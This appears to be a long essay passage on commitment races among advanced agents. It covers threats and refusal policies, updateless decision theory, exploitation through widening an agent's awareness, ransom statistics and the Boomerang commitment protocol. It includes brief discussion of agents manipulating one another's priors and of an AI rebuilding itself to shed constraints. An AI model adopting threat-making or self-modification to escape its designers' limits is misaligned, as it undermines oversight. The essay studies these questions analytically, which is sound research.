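Yudkowsky denied that sufficiently intelligent agents would play a game in which the more sophisticated player wins. He expected them to respond in a way that gives nobody a reason to try to outdo them, and to refuse any opponent who tried anyway. Soto agreed that a superintelligent agent could behave like that, but asked why most would. Never rewarding an opponent for being more sophisticated is itself a standard of fairness, and agents might not share it, just as they might not share any other. DiGiovanni made a similar point about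 Yudkowsky's claim that two rational agents would find a way to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. One of them might run a program that insists on a biased coin toss, which leaves the other barely better off than mutual betrayal would. He also took the lasting disagreement about decision theory among well-informed people as some evidence that agents won't converge.

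Nobody in this exchange claims that a refuser is safe from an opponent who has committed to a different standard. Yudkowsky's responder loses money to such opponents and accepts the loss. The participants disagree about how many such opponents there will be, and that number does not follow from the argument about what is rational.

### Refusing to look

John Wentworth, another contributor, thought the discussion had overlooked communication. A commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it, and the other side can commit to not finding out. In Chicken, a driver can wear a blindfold to defeat an opponent who throws away his steering wheel. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to throw away the wheel. Wentworth would add a laser scanner that beeps if the other car swerves, so the driver can still avoid some crashes.

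Kokotajlo answered that this moves the race to the choice of equipment without ending it. A driver with a blindfold and a scanner may lose to one with only a blindfold, who cannot react to anything, so each driver must now choose equipment before knowing what the other has brought. Refusing to look also commits a driver to acting on whatever they believed beforehand. Wentworth replied that leaving the scanner at home helps only if the other driver knows about it, which again requires communication.

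Schelling recommended that targets make themselves unavailable for messages, and threateners can do the same. Suppose a threatener in the numerical example doesn't find out a particular target's policy before deciding whether to threaten. It threatens everyone as long as it thinks that fewer than 20 targets in 21 refuse. A single target that refuses loses 100 without deterring the threat. The threatener can be influenced only by how often targets refuse in general, and each target has very little effect on that.

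*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies when it helps for one player to be able to simulate another. The simulator gives up some utility to learn what the other player will do, and the other player cannot react to being simulated. If this loss is so small that the simulator always simulates, the simulated player becomes the leader, meaning it can choose its action knowing that the simulator will see the choice and adapt.

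One of their games shows that the simulator can lose by this. The first player chooses up or down, and the second chooses left or right. Each cell lists the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the second player chooses left, which is better for it whatever the first player does. The first player then chooses down and gets 2. If the first player always simulates, it answers left with down, which gives the second player 1, and right with up, which gives the second player 2. The second player therefore chooses right, and the first player gets 1 instead of 2.

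A visible refusal policy works against a conditional threatener that inspects its target, because the threatener is then in the simulator's position. A target that inspects a committed threatener is in the same weak position and gives in. But Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always makes its best reply to what it sees, and they say this assumption limits how widely their results apply. Their model therefore doesn't cover a target that sees the threatener's commitment and refuses anyway.

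### Commitments that react to other commitments

The crime boss's hypnosis specifically targeted mayors who had been hypnotized themselves. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, mathematically analyze commitments like this, which nobody can revoke and which can depend on others' commitments. They have in mind smart contracts, programs that run on a public blockchain and that their creators can no longer control.

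Their introductory example is the sealed letters in which each new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. A letter ordering retaliation should deter an attack. But suppose an enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letter orders retaliation. An order to retaliate would then cause the attack it was meant to prevent. If Britain had moved first, it could have announced that it would attack unless its enemies renounced retaliation, and they would have had to comply.

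Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if adding such commitments does not change its equilibrium payoffs, whatever order the players commit in. The blackmail game in the numerical example is not resilient. If the threatener commits first, it can bind itself to carry out its threat against anyone who refuses, even someone who has committed to refusing, and the target gets −10 while the threatener gets +20. If the target commits first, both get 0.

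Resilience can depend on details that look harmless. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two published contracts for holding a buyer's money until the goods arrive. In one, a buyer who falsely disputes a delivery loses a deposit. A seller who commits first can refuse to send the goods unless the buyer commits to falsely disputing the delivery, and he will agree if the goods are worth more to him than the price and the deposit together. The seller gains nothing from this, so the attack requires her to be willing to hurt the buyer when she loses nothing by it. The other contract sends disputes to an arbiter who sometimes makes mistakes, so a false dispute might go against the seller, and the attack fails.

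They also prove that if a game is resilient when a given number of players can commit, it stays resilient when fewer can. Checking resilience is easy for two players who can see all of each other's moves, but no fast general method is known for larger games, and there probably isn't one. In an example with three players, the first threatens the second at the third's expense. The third player can protect the second by committing, before the other two do, to a response that makes the threat harmless. Committing last doesn't work, because by then the response would only hurt the third player. Armstrong's archduke would likewise have to make his announcement before the baron settled on blackmail.

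All these results rely on a standard game-theoretic solution concept, in which players who commit later give way to earlier commitments whenever doing so is better for them. Kokotajlo calls such players cowards. The results show how large the first mover's advantage is among them, but Yudkowsky claims that competent agents do not behave this way.

### Committing before looking

An April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would face no real pressure to commit quickly. An agent must commit before it simulates the other side, but it can think for as long as it likes before then. If both sides do this, neither can threaten the other into submission, because each will have bound itself before it sees a threat.

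Both sides may then have committed to demands that clash. The post proposes making the punishment for a clash proportionate. Suppose each side claims 51 percent of a pie. They start with 50 percent each, and each destroys whatever the other holds above 49 percent. Each then destroys a further half a percent of the pie, taken from the other's share, for every percent by which its own share falls short of 51. These losses prompt more destruction until the shares settle at 47 percent each. The second step discourages greed. Without it, a side that claimed 70 percent would get 70 from a timid opponent and still get 49 from a firm one, so it would lose nothing by trying.

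According to the post, superintelligent agents are likely to guess each other's claims well enough to keep any overlap small. This accuracy matters because, under the same rule, each side's share falls three percentage points below half for every point by which both claims exceed half. If both claimed 60 percent, each would get 20 percent, and if both claimed two thirds, they would destroy the whole pie.

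A few days later, the author added two notes withdrawing much of the original confidence. The first, on 13 April, put the chance that the solution works at 75 percent, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough for a threat to influence it. The second, on 16 April, reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent that refuses all other threats could still yield to an opponent that had become immovable before learning that the agent would make this exception. On the post's assumptions, the exception reduces the agent's losses and gives nobody a reason to become immovable, since it excludes everyone who did so to benefit from it. But if sensible agents adopt the exception, becoming immovable without thinking about how others will respond is a winning strategy after all, and the race resumes.

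A reader of *The Blackmail Equation* had proposed almost the same exception for the countess and considered it a merit. She would pay only blackmailers who would have blackmailed her anyway, and only if nobody had made them that way because of such exceptions. The discriminating mayors follow a cruder version of this rule. In all these cases, the exception appeals to an individual target for the same reason, and it helps exactly those threateners who commit to a threat without first checking the target's policy.

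One commenter on the 2025 post thought refusal could still work. An agent that turns itself into a rock with an ultimatum chose to do so, and refusing the rock's demand punishes that choice. If most rocks were once greedy bargainers who hid their origins, it makes sense to suspect every rock. The post's author came to think that this might be the better argument, but noted that the refusal has to influence the earlier decision of an agent that may have been too simple to predict it. This is possible only if the simple agent could understand some of the reasoning behind the refusal.

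### Evidence from kidnapping

Dai argued that people are bad at resisting threats, pointing out that governments often negotiate with terrorists. Kokotajlo replied that most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. Both claims are about actual threateners, and some governments have maintained a public policy of refusal long enough for researchers to study its effects.

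RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) traces the American policy to a remark by President Nixon in 1973. Terrorists in Sudan were holding two Americans, and Nixon told a questioner that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard this on the news, and hours later they murdered both Americans and a Belgian official. Nixon's answer about this one case came too late to deter the kidnappers, who already held their hostages, but it then became general policy.

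A policy of refusing to give in to threats is supposed to discourage later ones. A RAND study in the 1970s found little correlation between a government's negotiating policy and further political kidnappings. Kidnappers gained publicity, spread alarm and threw governments into crisis even when nobody met their demands. They also made most of their demands on foreign governments, so Washington's refusal often did not decide whether a kidnapping would succeed. Brian Jenkins returned to the question in a 2018 RAND paper reviewing 45 years of kidnappings. It reports that more recent research also casts doubt on the deterrent effect, although one study supports it.

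Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) do find a large effect in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They sorted countries into three groups by how often each grants concessions, and fitted a statistical model of kidnappings over time that lets the underlying rate jump at certain dates. They estimate that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged between 64 and 87 percent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group. From 1978 to 2013 the range is 26 to 57 percent.

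*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, from the think tank New America, draws on a database of Westerners taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. Of the American hostages, 43 percent had died, were still captive or were unaccounted for, compared with 19 percent of all Western hostages. Most of the 90 Western hostages murdered by their captors between 2001 and 2016 were American or British, and both governments refuse to pay ransoms. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* reports that eight in ten European Union hostages of jihadist groups went free, compared with one in three Britons and one in four Americans. It found no evidence that refusing to pay had made Americans and Britons less likely to be captured.

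The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Americans were the most frequent victims in the period Brandt and colleagues studied, but Sandler argues that they would be the leading target under any policy and that paying would have made matters worse. Comparing nationalities cannot test this, because nobody can observe how many Americans kidnappers would have taken if the US government had paid. Tracking changes over time, as Brandt and colleagues do, is a better test. But a run of successful kidnappings may also mean that a region has become lawless, which would lead to more kidnappings whether or not anyone paid.

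As a rough exercise, suppose the higher estimates measure the difference between paying and refusing. If a country that pays suffers 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings than one that refuses, then of every 164 to 187 kidnappings of its citizens, 100 would have happened even if it had refused. The share of unconditional threateners is therefore between 53 and 61 percent. With the payoffs in the numerical example, refusing is better only if that share is below 10 percent, so a country should pay.

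However, those payoffs make refusing ten times as bad as paying, and the ratio is probably smaller for hostages. Counting only hostages who die or stay missing, it is 43 to 19 in New America's figures, or about 2.3 to 1. Refusal would therefore save hostages on balance only if paying made kidnappings more than about 2.3 times as frequent, and even the highest estimate is 1.87 times. This calculation combines two quite different datasets. It also leaves out the attacks that ransoms pay for and any effect on other countries' citizens, and a government might reasonably refuse on those grounds even if refusal deterred no kidnappers. New America estimates, though, that ransoms made up no more than about 4 percent of the Islamic State's income in 2014.

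Ransomware, with which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money for the key, resembles the model more closely in one respect, because an attacker whom nobody pays gets little useful publicity. But an attack takes few resources. If the threatener lost 0.1 instead of 1 when a threat failed, threats in the numerical example would remain worthwhile until more than 99.5 percent of targets refused. On those assumptions, a ban on payments would make attacks unprofitable only if almost every target obeyed it and attackers knew this. A ban that covered only some targets would protect them only if attackers could identify them beforehand.

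Figures like these are better evidence about people than about the agents in the theoretical dispute. Kidnappers cannot read a government's source code, and governments that officially refuse sometimes pay, so a kidnapper may reasonably doubt that this one will hold out, and even a small doubt can make a threat worthwhile. Many kidnappers also gain from a refusal. When a group benefits from murdering a hostage for propaganda, its demand is closer to what Parfit calls a warning than to a threat, and no theory of deterrence predicts that refusal would discourage it. A weak effect in the data is therefore compatible with refusal working well against threateners who know the policy and lose by carrying out their threats.

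Even a strong effect would not settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and his critics, because kidnappers cannot reliably bind themselves in response to a government's policy. The hostage data reflect the mix of conditional and unconditional threateners when commitments are hard to make and verify. Both kinds of commitment become easier for agents that can alter and display their own code, and the data don't show which kind would gain more.

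## Whether a right to withdraw can be exploited

If an agent displays its own code, a threatener who can read the conditions under which it will drop a commitment may try to bring them about. Under the open-minded rule, a target withdraws its refusal policy only if it thinks of a possibility it had missed and decides that the policy was a mistake by the prior it should have had. This right to withdraw is narrow, but a conditional threatener can still profit from it in some cases, and researchers disagree about how much this matters.

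### Exploitation by widening awareness

Macé and colleagues give a definition in two parts. An agent's way of choosing policies makes it exploitable if, for some decision problem, some prior and some type of adversary, the following both hold:

- The adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new.
- Against that type of adversary, the policy the agent now thinks best does worse than the one it thought best before, judging both by its new beliefs.

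The comparison covers only one type of adversary, so an agent can be exploitable even when its policy is the best one on average over all types.

Suppose again that the target has committed to refusing and doesn't think of unconditional threateners until a threat arrives. It then decides that its prior should have put their share at 0.2. Under this revised prior, the target loses 20 on average by refusing and 10 by paying, so the open-minded target pays.

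A conditional threatener who can read the target's policy foresees this. It would leave a closed-minded target alone, because that target would disregard the discovery and refuse to pay. But it would threaten an open-minded target, because it knows the threat will make that target think of unconditional threateners and pay 10. The threatener doesn't have to be unconditional, or pretend to be, for this to work.

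| Threatener | Share | Target refuses | Target pays | Difference made by paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 0.2 | −100 | −10 | +90 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Average | | −20 | −10 | +10 |

Paying saves 90 in a fifth of cases and loses 10 in the rest, so the average gain is 18 − 8 = 10. If paying saves 90 in a share p of cases, the average gain is 90p − 10(1 − p), which is positive when p is above the usual break-even point of one tenth.

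A target that had always known about unconditional threateners, and had put their share at 0.2, would also pay. The same conditional threateners would threaten it and take the same 10. By the definition, nobody exploits this target, because nobody has widened its awareness. Defenders of the open-minded rule use this comparison to argue that the open-minded target ends up no worse off than if it had been fully aware from the start.

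The balance depends on counting the threateners whom paying would attract. Suppose there are a hundred threateners, twenty of them unconditional, so that refusing costs 2,000 and paying costs 1,000. If news that the target pays attracts another hundred conditional threateners, who would not otherwise have threatened it, then paying costs 2,000 as well. The target should have included these newcomers in its prior, which would have put the unconditional share at 20 in 200, the break-even point.

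### A rule that rules out exploitation

Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always act optimally by its revised prior and also avoid exploitation. In the example, paying is optimal but leaves the target exploitable. The target can avoid exploitation by refusing, but that is not optimal. Yielding at random does not help, because even at the highest rate that keeps conditional threateners away, the target loses about 19.1 on average, compared with only 10 if it pays.

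When p is below one tenth, there is no conflict, because the open-minded target refuses anyway. So in this example the target can be exploited in exactly the cases where being open-minded changes what it does.

Macé and colleagues also describe a more flexible rule than closed-mindedness. An agent revises its policy after a discovery unless revising would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps the policies it accepted before. A target that had committed to keeping its savings in one bank, and then realized that banks can fail, could move its money, since no adversary profits from that. But it would respond to threats just as it would under closed-mindedness, because paying always gives conditional threateners a profit.

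They reject the alternative because they think it gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. In an extreme case, the target concludes that 99 percent of threateners are unconditional. It would then lose 99 on average by refusing and 10 by paying, but under the rule it must still refuse. Refusing denies 10 to only the one threatener in a hundred who isn't unconditional, so the protection is worth 0.1 on average.

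The target also cannot count on avoiding this situation. Conditional threateners leave it alone, so it will learn of unconditional threateners when it meets one. It must then follow a policy it considers a mistake and lose 100.

A target's distrust of its own revisions isn't enough to justify the alternative, because the revisions could err towards refusing as well as towards paying. Suppose the right figure is 2 percent, and the target wrongly revises it to 20. It now pays and loses 10 per threatener, when it would have lost 2 by refusing. If the right figure is 20 percent and the target wrongly settles on 2, it refuses and loses 20, when it would have lost 10 by paying. The first error adds 8 to its loss and the second adds 10, so distrust alone doesn't favour refusing. The target would need some reason to think that its revisions lean towards paying, such as an adversary's influence over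 them.

### Can a threatener choose what the target learns?

Kokotajlo expected adversaries to acquire this influence. If an agent behaves in a "crazy" way that others had not foreseen, they will add the behaviour to their priors, perhaps with a substantial probability, and may conclude from those new priors that they should have committed to going along with it. An agent that understands this has a reason to adopt outlandish commitments before others adopt theirs. Kokotajlo saw this as another commitment race, and asked why such influence is any less objectionable than ordinary exploitation, where someone learns that you give in to threats and threatens you for that reason.

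The defenders answered that the rule makes it safer for agents in a race to keep thinking, because they can still correct a commitment that rested on a poor prior. They also said the rule gives adversaries better incentives. Any fact an adversary creates can sway an agent that updates on everything, but an open-minded agent responds only to new possibilities, so adversaries can gain only by showing the agent things it would have wanted to know beforehand.

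Kokotajlo's objection is weaker than it first looks. He granted that the target would not revise its prior in response to an act the prior already covers, and thought this might solve part of the problem, though not all of it. A threatener can therefore surprise the target with each possibility only once. The surprise also fails if the revised prior is below one tenth, because the target then refuses, and a threatener who has bound itself to carry out the threat loses 1. If the target asks only what it should have believed before any threat arrived, the threatener cannot raise the prior by threatening harder.

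But the threatener may be able to raise the probability that the target gives to unconditional threateners just by talking. Suppose the target knows of nine conditional kinds of threatener and one unconditional kind, the malicious, and gives each kind equal probability, as the principle of indifference suggests. The unconditional share is then one tenth. If the threatener mentions a second unconditional kind, people who have had themselves hypnotised, the share rises to two elevenths, or about 18 percent, and the target gives in, even though only the number of descriptions has changed.

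The defenders' reply also assumes that an adversary who reveals some relevant facts reveals enough of them. Suppose that a target aware of everything relevant would put the share of malicious threateners at 5 percent, because it would know that most societies imprison people who threaten others regardless of profit. A threatener can mention that such people exist without mentioning that most societies imprison them. The target then estimates the share at 20 percent and pays 10, when it would have lost only 5 on average by refusing. It would have done better to learn nothing, even though everything it learned was true and was something it would have wanted to know.

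Even full disclosure by a conditional threatener may be of little use to the target. The target needs to know about unconditional threateners when one of them threatens it, and that threat would have made the target think of them in time to pay. The target therefore gives the conditional threatener 10 without gaining any knowledge it would otherwise have lacked when it needed it.

### How much present knowledge to use

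An agent that asks what it should have committed to has to imagine an earlier self deciding. In the discussion of commitment races, one participant proposed that someone facing blackmail should do whatever they would have committed to if they had considered the situation beforehand with their present intelligence. Kokotajlo asked what present intelligence includes. A person's intelligence is partly accumulated experience, and they may have learned from that experience that people keep threatening them.

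If the imagined self knows too much, it expects threats and decides to give in, so others can bully the agent. If it knows too little, it makes commitments that look foolish in hindsight, and the agent is stuck with them. Kokotajlo recalled hearing of several ways to decide how much the imagined self should know, all of which had one problem or the other.

The open-minded rule draws the line between possibilities, which the imagined self knows, and evidence, which it does not. That works in simple cases, but harder ones mix the two. Suppose that after ten years of receiving threats, the target has come to believe that pride moves people more than profit does. That belief might be a general principle for setting priors, or it might just summarise the threats the target has received. If the principle puts the share of threateners moved by pride at 30 percent, and the target would otherwise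 have said 5 percent, then whether the target pays depends on how it classifies the belief.

Demski gives a reason to let agents use more of what they know. Agents need a broad prior to learn what sort of world they live in, but an agent that never revises a broad prior may keep acting to do well in worlds it ruled out long ago. He imagines a prior that assigns a 50 percent chance to a world of lizards who greatly reward agents for not being updateless. An updateless agent with that prior will still behave as the lizards would like after it has seen that it is on Earth.

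A similar prior could defeat a refusal policy. If 2 percent of threateners are unconditional, refusing beats paying by 8 on average. But a 1 percent prior chance of lizards who would give 1,000 to any agent with a policy of paying adds 10 to the value of that policy, which makes paying the better choice. The target would then pay every threatener on Earth, even though it knows it will never meet the lizards.

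Demski therefore considers a requirement that for every fact, there comes a time after which the agent acts as if it had updated on it. He offers this as a way to describe the problem and doesn't insist on it as a principle of rationality. Used against threats, it would reward patience. Suppose the target refuses a persistent threatener N times, then accepts that he is unconditional and pays him every time after that. The threatener loses 1 on each refusal and gains 20 on each later payment. If he values each threat 1 percent less than the one before, persisting is profitable unless N is at least 303. By then the target has lost 100 on 303 occasions. (The calculation is an application of Demski's condition to the numerical example and does not appear in his essay.)

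He also argues that agents can be unsure which prior is correct. Suppose programmers know exactly what people value and can build an updateless AI system, but have two candidates for the human prior. Choosing the wrong one would be catastrophic by the standards of the right one, and giving each equal weight could be catastrophic too. The programmers would surely want the system to find out which was right and act on the answer. Demski thinks people are in the same position with respect to their own priors, and should revise them as they learn which beliefs they endorse. This would let a target correct a careless estimate as well as an incomplete one, but adversaries could also try to influence the target's opinion about which prior is correct.

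Demski raises the objection that any retreat from updatelessness gives the agent a reason to rebuild itself without the retreat. He replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that even a fully updateless agent would choose to stay as it was. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched some basic results on when agents keep their properties over time, covering several versions of updateless decision theory.

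### Facts that follow from calculation alone

Kokotajlo had a further worry about the imagined earlier self. Separating evidence from possibilities might protect an agent from facts it observes, but the agent could also learn by reasoning. A mathematical truth does not depend on which world the agent is in, so there seems to be nothing to set aside. He suspected that the race would start again among agents trying to influence one another's reasoning, and he doubted that knowledge from observation and knowledge from reasoning are clearly distinct.

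The difficulty arises as soon as a target can read a threatener's code and prove that the threatener will threaten it whatever it does. Under the open-minded rule, the target must use the probability it should have assigned to this result before doing the calculation. If the target chooses 1, on the grounds that the result was always going to be true, it gives in. If it sets the proof aside, it needs a probability for the output of a program it has already worked out, and there is no agreed method for assigning one. A defender of the rule accepted this but pointed out that every decision theory that assigns probabilities to logical statements has the same problem.

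One participant suggested accepting the problem and having the agent update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent would never be worse off, by its own standards, for thinking clearly, and it could still pay in the standard counterfactual mugging. It would do badly if the predictor used an unknown digit of pi instead of a coin, but the participant thought such cases too rare to worry about. Oddly, the agent would keep to its policy of refusing a crime boss if it only watched him have himself hypnotised into carrying out his threat, but it would pay if he published code from which it could prove that he would carry it out. The boss would therefore have a strong reason to publish the code.

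### Soto's argument from priors

Martín Soto doubts that there is a general rule for when an agent should let new information affect its decisions. In Chicken, a driver who reacts to the other driver avoids crashes but lets the other driver force him to swerve. Soto sees the same trade-off with any information that might influence a choice.

Soto argues that if an agent learns everything first and then decides what to use, that decision would depend on everything the agent had learned, so others could influence the decision by influencing what the agent learns. If the decision doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, it must come from the agent's prior, and the agent is updateless after all.

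Yudkowsky objected to the suggestion that updateless agents are afraid of information. He argued that an updateless agent can learn anything, because it will respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said he had been simplifying when he described agents as scared to learn. His concern was how an agent decides in advance which facts its later acts will depend on. An agent with one prior will make its acts depend on a fact that an agent with another prior ignores, and when the two meet, their policies may clash.

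The numerical example shows this in a simple form. The threshold of one tenth follows from the payoffs, but the target must estimate the share itself. A target that estimates 5 percent and one that estimates 30 percent can both apply the formula correctly and reach opposite answers. A conditional threatener exploits only the target that estimates 30 percent.

Soto argued that more capable agents may not solve this problem, and compared it to the board game Go. Beating a human player is a fixed task that gets easier as a program improves, but beating a copy of itself doesn't get easier, because the copy improves too. Similarly, agents that get better at coordinating may also get better at tricking each other. He thought it less likely than not that most superintelligent systems would settle on the same neatly defined degree of updatelessness, though he allowed that most thinking might be safe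 in practice.

Soto thinks the open-minded rule explores which partial commitments look best given what people currently know about game theory, and that the trade-off remains. A defender answered that the rule itself can require an agent to close its mind if the agent knows of specific reasons to do so, and that if it knows of none, it would be arbitrary to assume that they exist. That seems a fair defence of using the rule, but it doesn't answer Soto's point, since the agent still needs a prior to judge how serious the known reasons are.

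### Testing for exploitation

Even if no general rule is available, designers might still protect an agent in the situations it is likely to meet. Kokotajlo's proposed constraint against exploitation relies on a test for whether the agent would be exploited in a situation it imagines. The agent either refuses to do anything that scores too high on this test or treats being exploited as an enormous loss.

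The test is hard to set. At a revised prior p of 0.2, a threat has an 80 percent chance of coming from someone who would have left a firm refuser alone. If the agent rejects any payment that is more likely than not to reward an exploiter, it refuses, and loses 20 on average instead of the 10 it would lose by paying. If the agent instead counts being exploited as an extra loss of K, it pays only when 10 + (1 − p)K is less than 100p. At p = 0.2, any K above 12.5 makes it refuse. With K at 1,000, it refuses until p reaches about 92 percent. A large K therefore restores the rule that Macé and colleagues rejected in almost every case, while a small K lets some exploiters get paid. The test doesn't determine K, so whoever sets it has to decide how much an exploited payment matters.

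An adversary who can simulate the agent might also search for a demand that exploits it without failing the test. Kokotajlo proposed counting any demand found this way as exploitation, which would leave the agent exposed only to simulators it doesn't know about. He would also let the agent revise its test through moral and philosophical reasoning, as later generations reinterpret a constitution. The agent would apply its current test to that reasoning, which should stop a threatener from arguing the test away. But if the original test was too strict, the agent may reject the argument for loosening it as another attempt at exploitation.

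### Postponing thought about adversaries

Kokotajlo also suggests that an agent keep learning but avoid thinking in detail about what hostile agents might do. It would first work out general theories of cooperation and commitment, then adopt a bargaining strategy with good properties, and only then consider particular opponents. That way, it would not have to choose between committing in ignorance and learning something that weakens its position.

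For this to work, the agent must know roughly which thoughts are dangerous before it has them. Soto pointed out that an agent can predict its opponents' likely actions with even basic reasoning about incentives. But he also thought that agents might notice that discoveries in some areas are usually harmless, and that people could direct a new AI system towards a few ideas that already look safe, such as safe Pareto improvements. Kokotajlo was fairly optimistic that agents can be careful enough for long enough.

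Postponement doesn't protect a target once somebody threatens it. In the example, the threat made the open-minded target think of unconditional threateners without having looked for them, and a threatener that wants to widen the target's awareness will not wait for the target to finish its theory. Before anyone threatens it, a target could decide how it will set priors for possibilities it hasn't yet thought of, so that an adversary has less room to influence those priors later.

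### The Boomerang protocol

The most detailed safeguard, the Boomerang protocol, gives everyone a limited right to withdraw. It requires a shared system for making commitments, such as a public blockchain or an international body, that records when each commitment was published. A commitment can become binding only after a fixed period following publication. Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and reveals the decision afterwards. This decision can depend on another agent's decision only if that agent's commitment becomes binding first.

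In the worked example, two drivers play Chicken with a waiting period of one minute. If both go straight, each loses 100. If only one does, that driver gains 10 and the other loses 20. One second after the start, Alice publishes a commitment to go straight. Bob, who has not noticed, publishes the same commitment a second later. With ordinary commitments, they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can see before the minute is up that he was second, and he submits a decision to withdraw his commitment unless Alice withdraws hers. Alice is not allowed to make her decision depend on his. She keeps her commitment and goes straight, and Bob swerves.

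Another rule lets them bargain. Bob can offer that, if Alice withdraws and stops her car, he will stop too, publicly declare her the braver driver, and pay her 1. He can let her make her decision depend on this later offer. Alice then gets 11 instead of 10, and Bob loses 1 instead of 20.

Anyone who learns an agent's sealed decision before the commitment binds can cancel that commitment. This rule is meant to stop agents from leaking their decisions early and so starting a new race. The author hoped to confine the race to a single moment at the beginning.

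One critic argued that an agent loses value by keeping any means of revoking a commitment. In ordinary Chicken, a driver who is confident that she moved first against a rational opponent should commit permanently. If she can still withdraw, an opponent who commits in the meantime may scare her into swerving. The critic thought the option to withdraw doesn't help the second driver either, since he could always have chosen not to commit. The critic made the same complaint about the open-minded rule, which he thought gives too much weight to opponents who will not yield.

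The complaint is only partly right about the open-minded rule, since at a revised prior of 0.2 the target saves more with unconditional threateners than it gives away to conditional ones. It is mostly wrong about the protocol. A defender replied that Alice can withdraw but Bob can't make her, and that her commitment binds while he still has time to change his. She therefore keeps her advantage. Bob needs the right to withdraw because he committed before news of her commitment reached him. The critic answered that delayed news and side payments are major departures from the standard game, and that each on its own would have a simpler solution. That may be so, but delayed news is not an unusual assumption, and it is one of the main ways two sensible agents could end up with commitments that clash.

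The protocol does less for someone facing blackmail. Suppose a threatener publishes a commitment to punish refusal, and a second later the target, unaware of it, publishes a commitment to refuse. The target came second, so it withdraws and pays 10. If the target had published two seconds earlier, a conditional threatener would have withdrawn and left it alone. The protocol prevents the loss of 100, but it rewards whichever side publishes first, so to avoid paying, a target has to publish its refusal policy before any threatener publishes a threat.

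The author listed several ways around the rules. An agent might refuse to withdraw even after coming second, to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. It could also announce its decision and pay a trusted proxy to seal and submit it, which would make the decision believable before the waiting period ended. But the author thought the hardest part would be getting everyone to use the shared system, because an agent that can bind itself elsewhere has no need to wait. Penalties for outside commitments might help if others could detect them and agreed to share the burden of punishing them. A threatener that binds itself by rewriting its own code would be difficult to catch, but it would still have to show the new code to its target for the threat to work.
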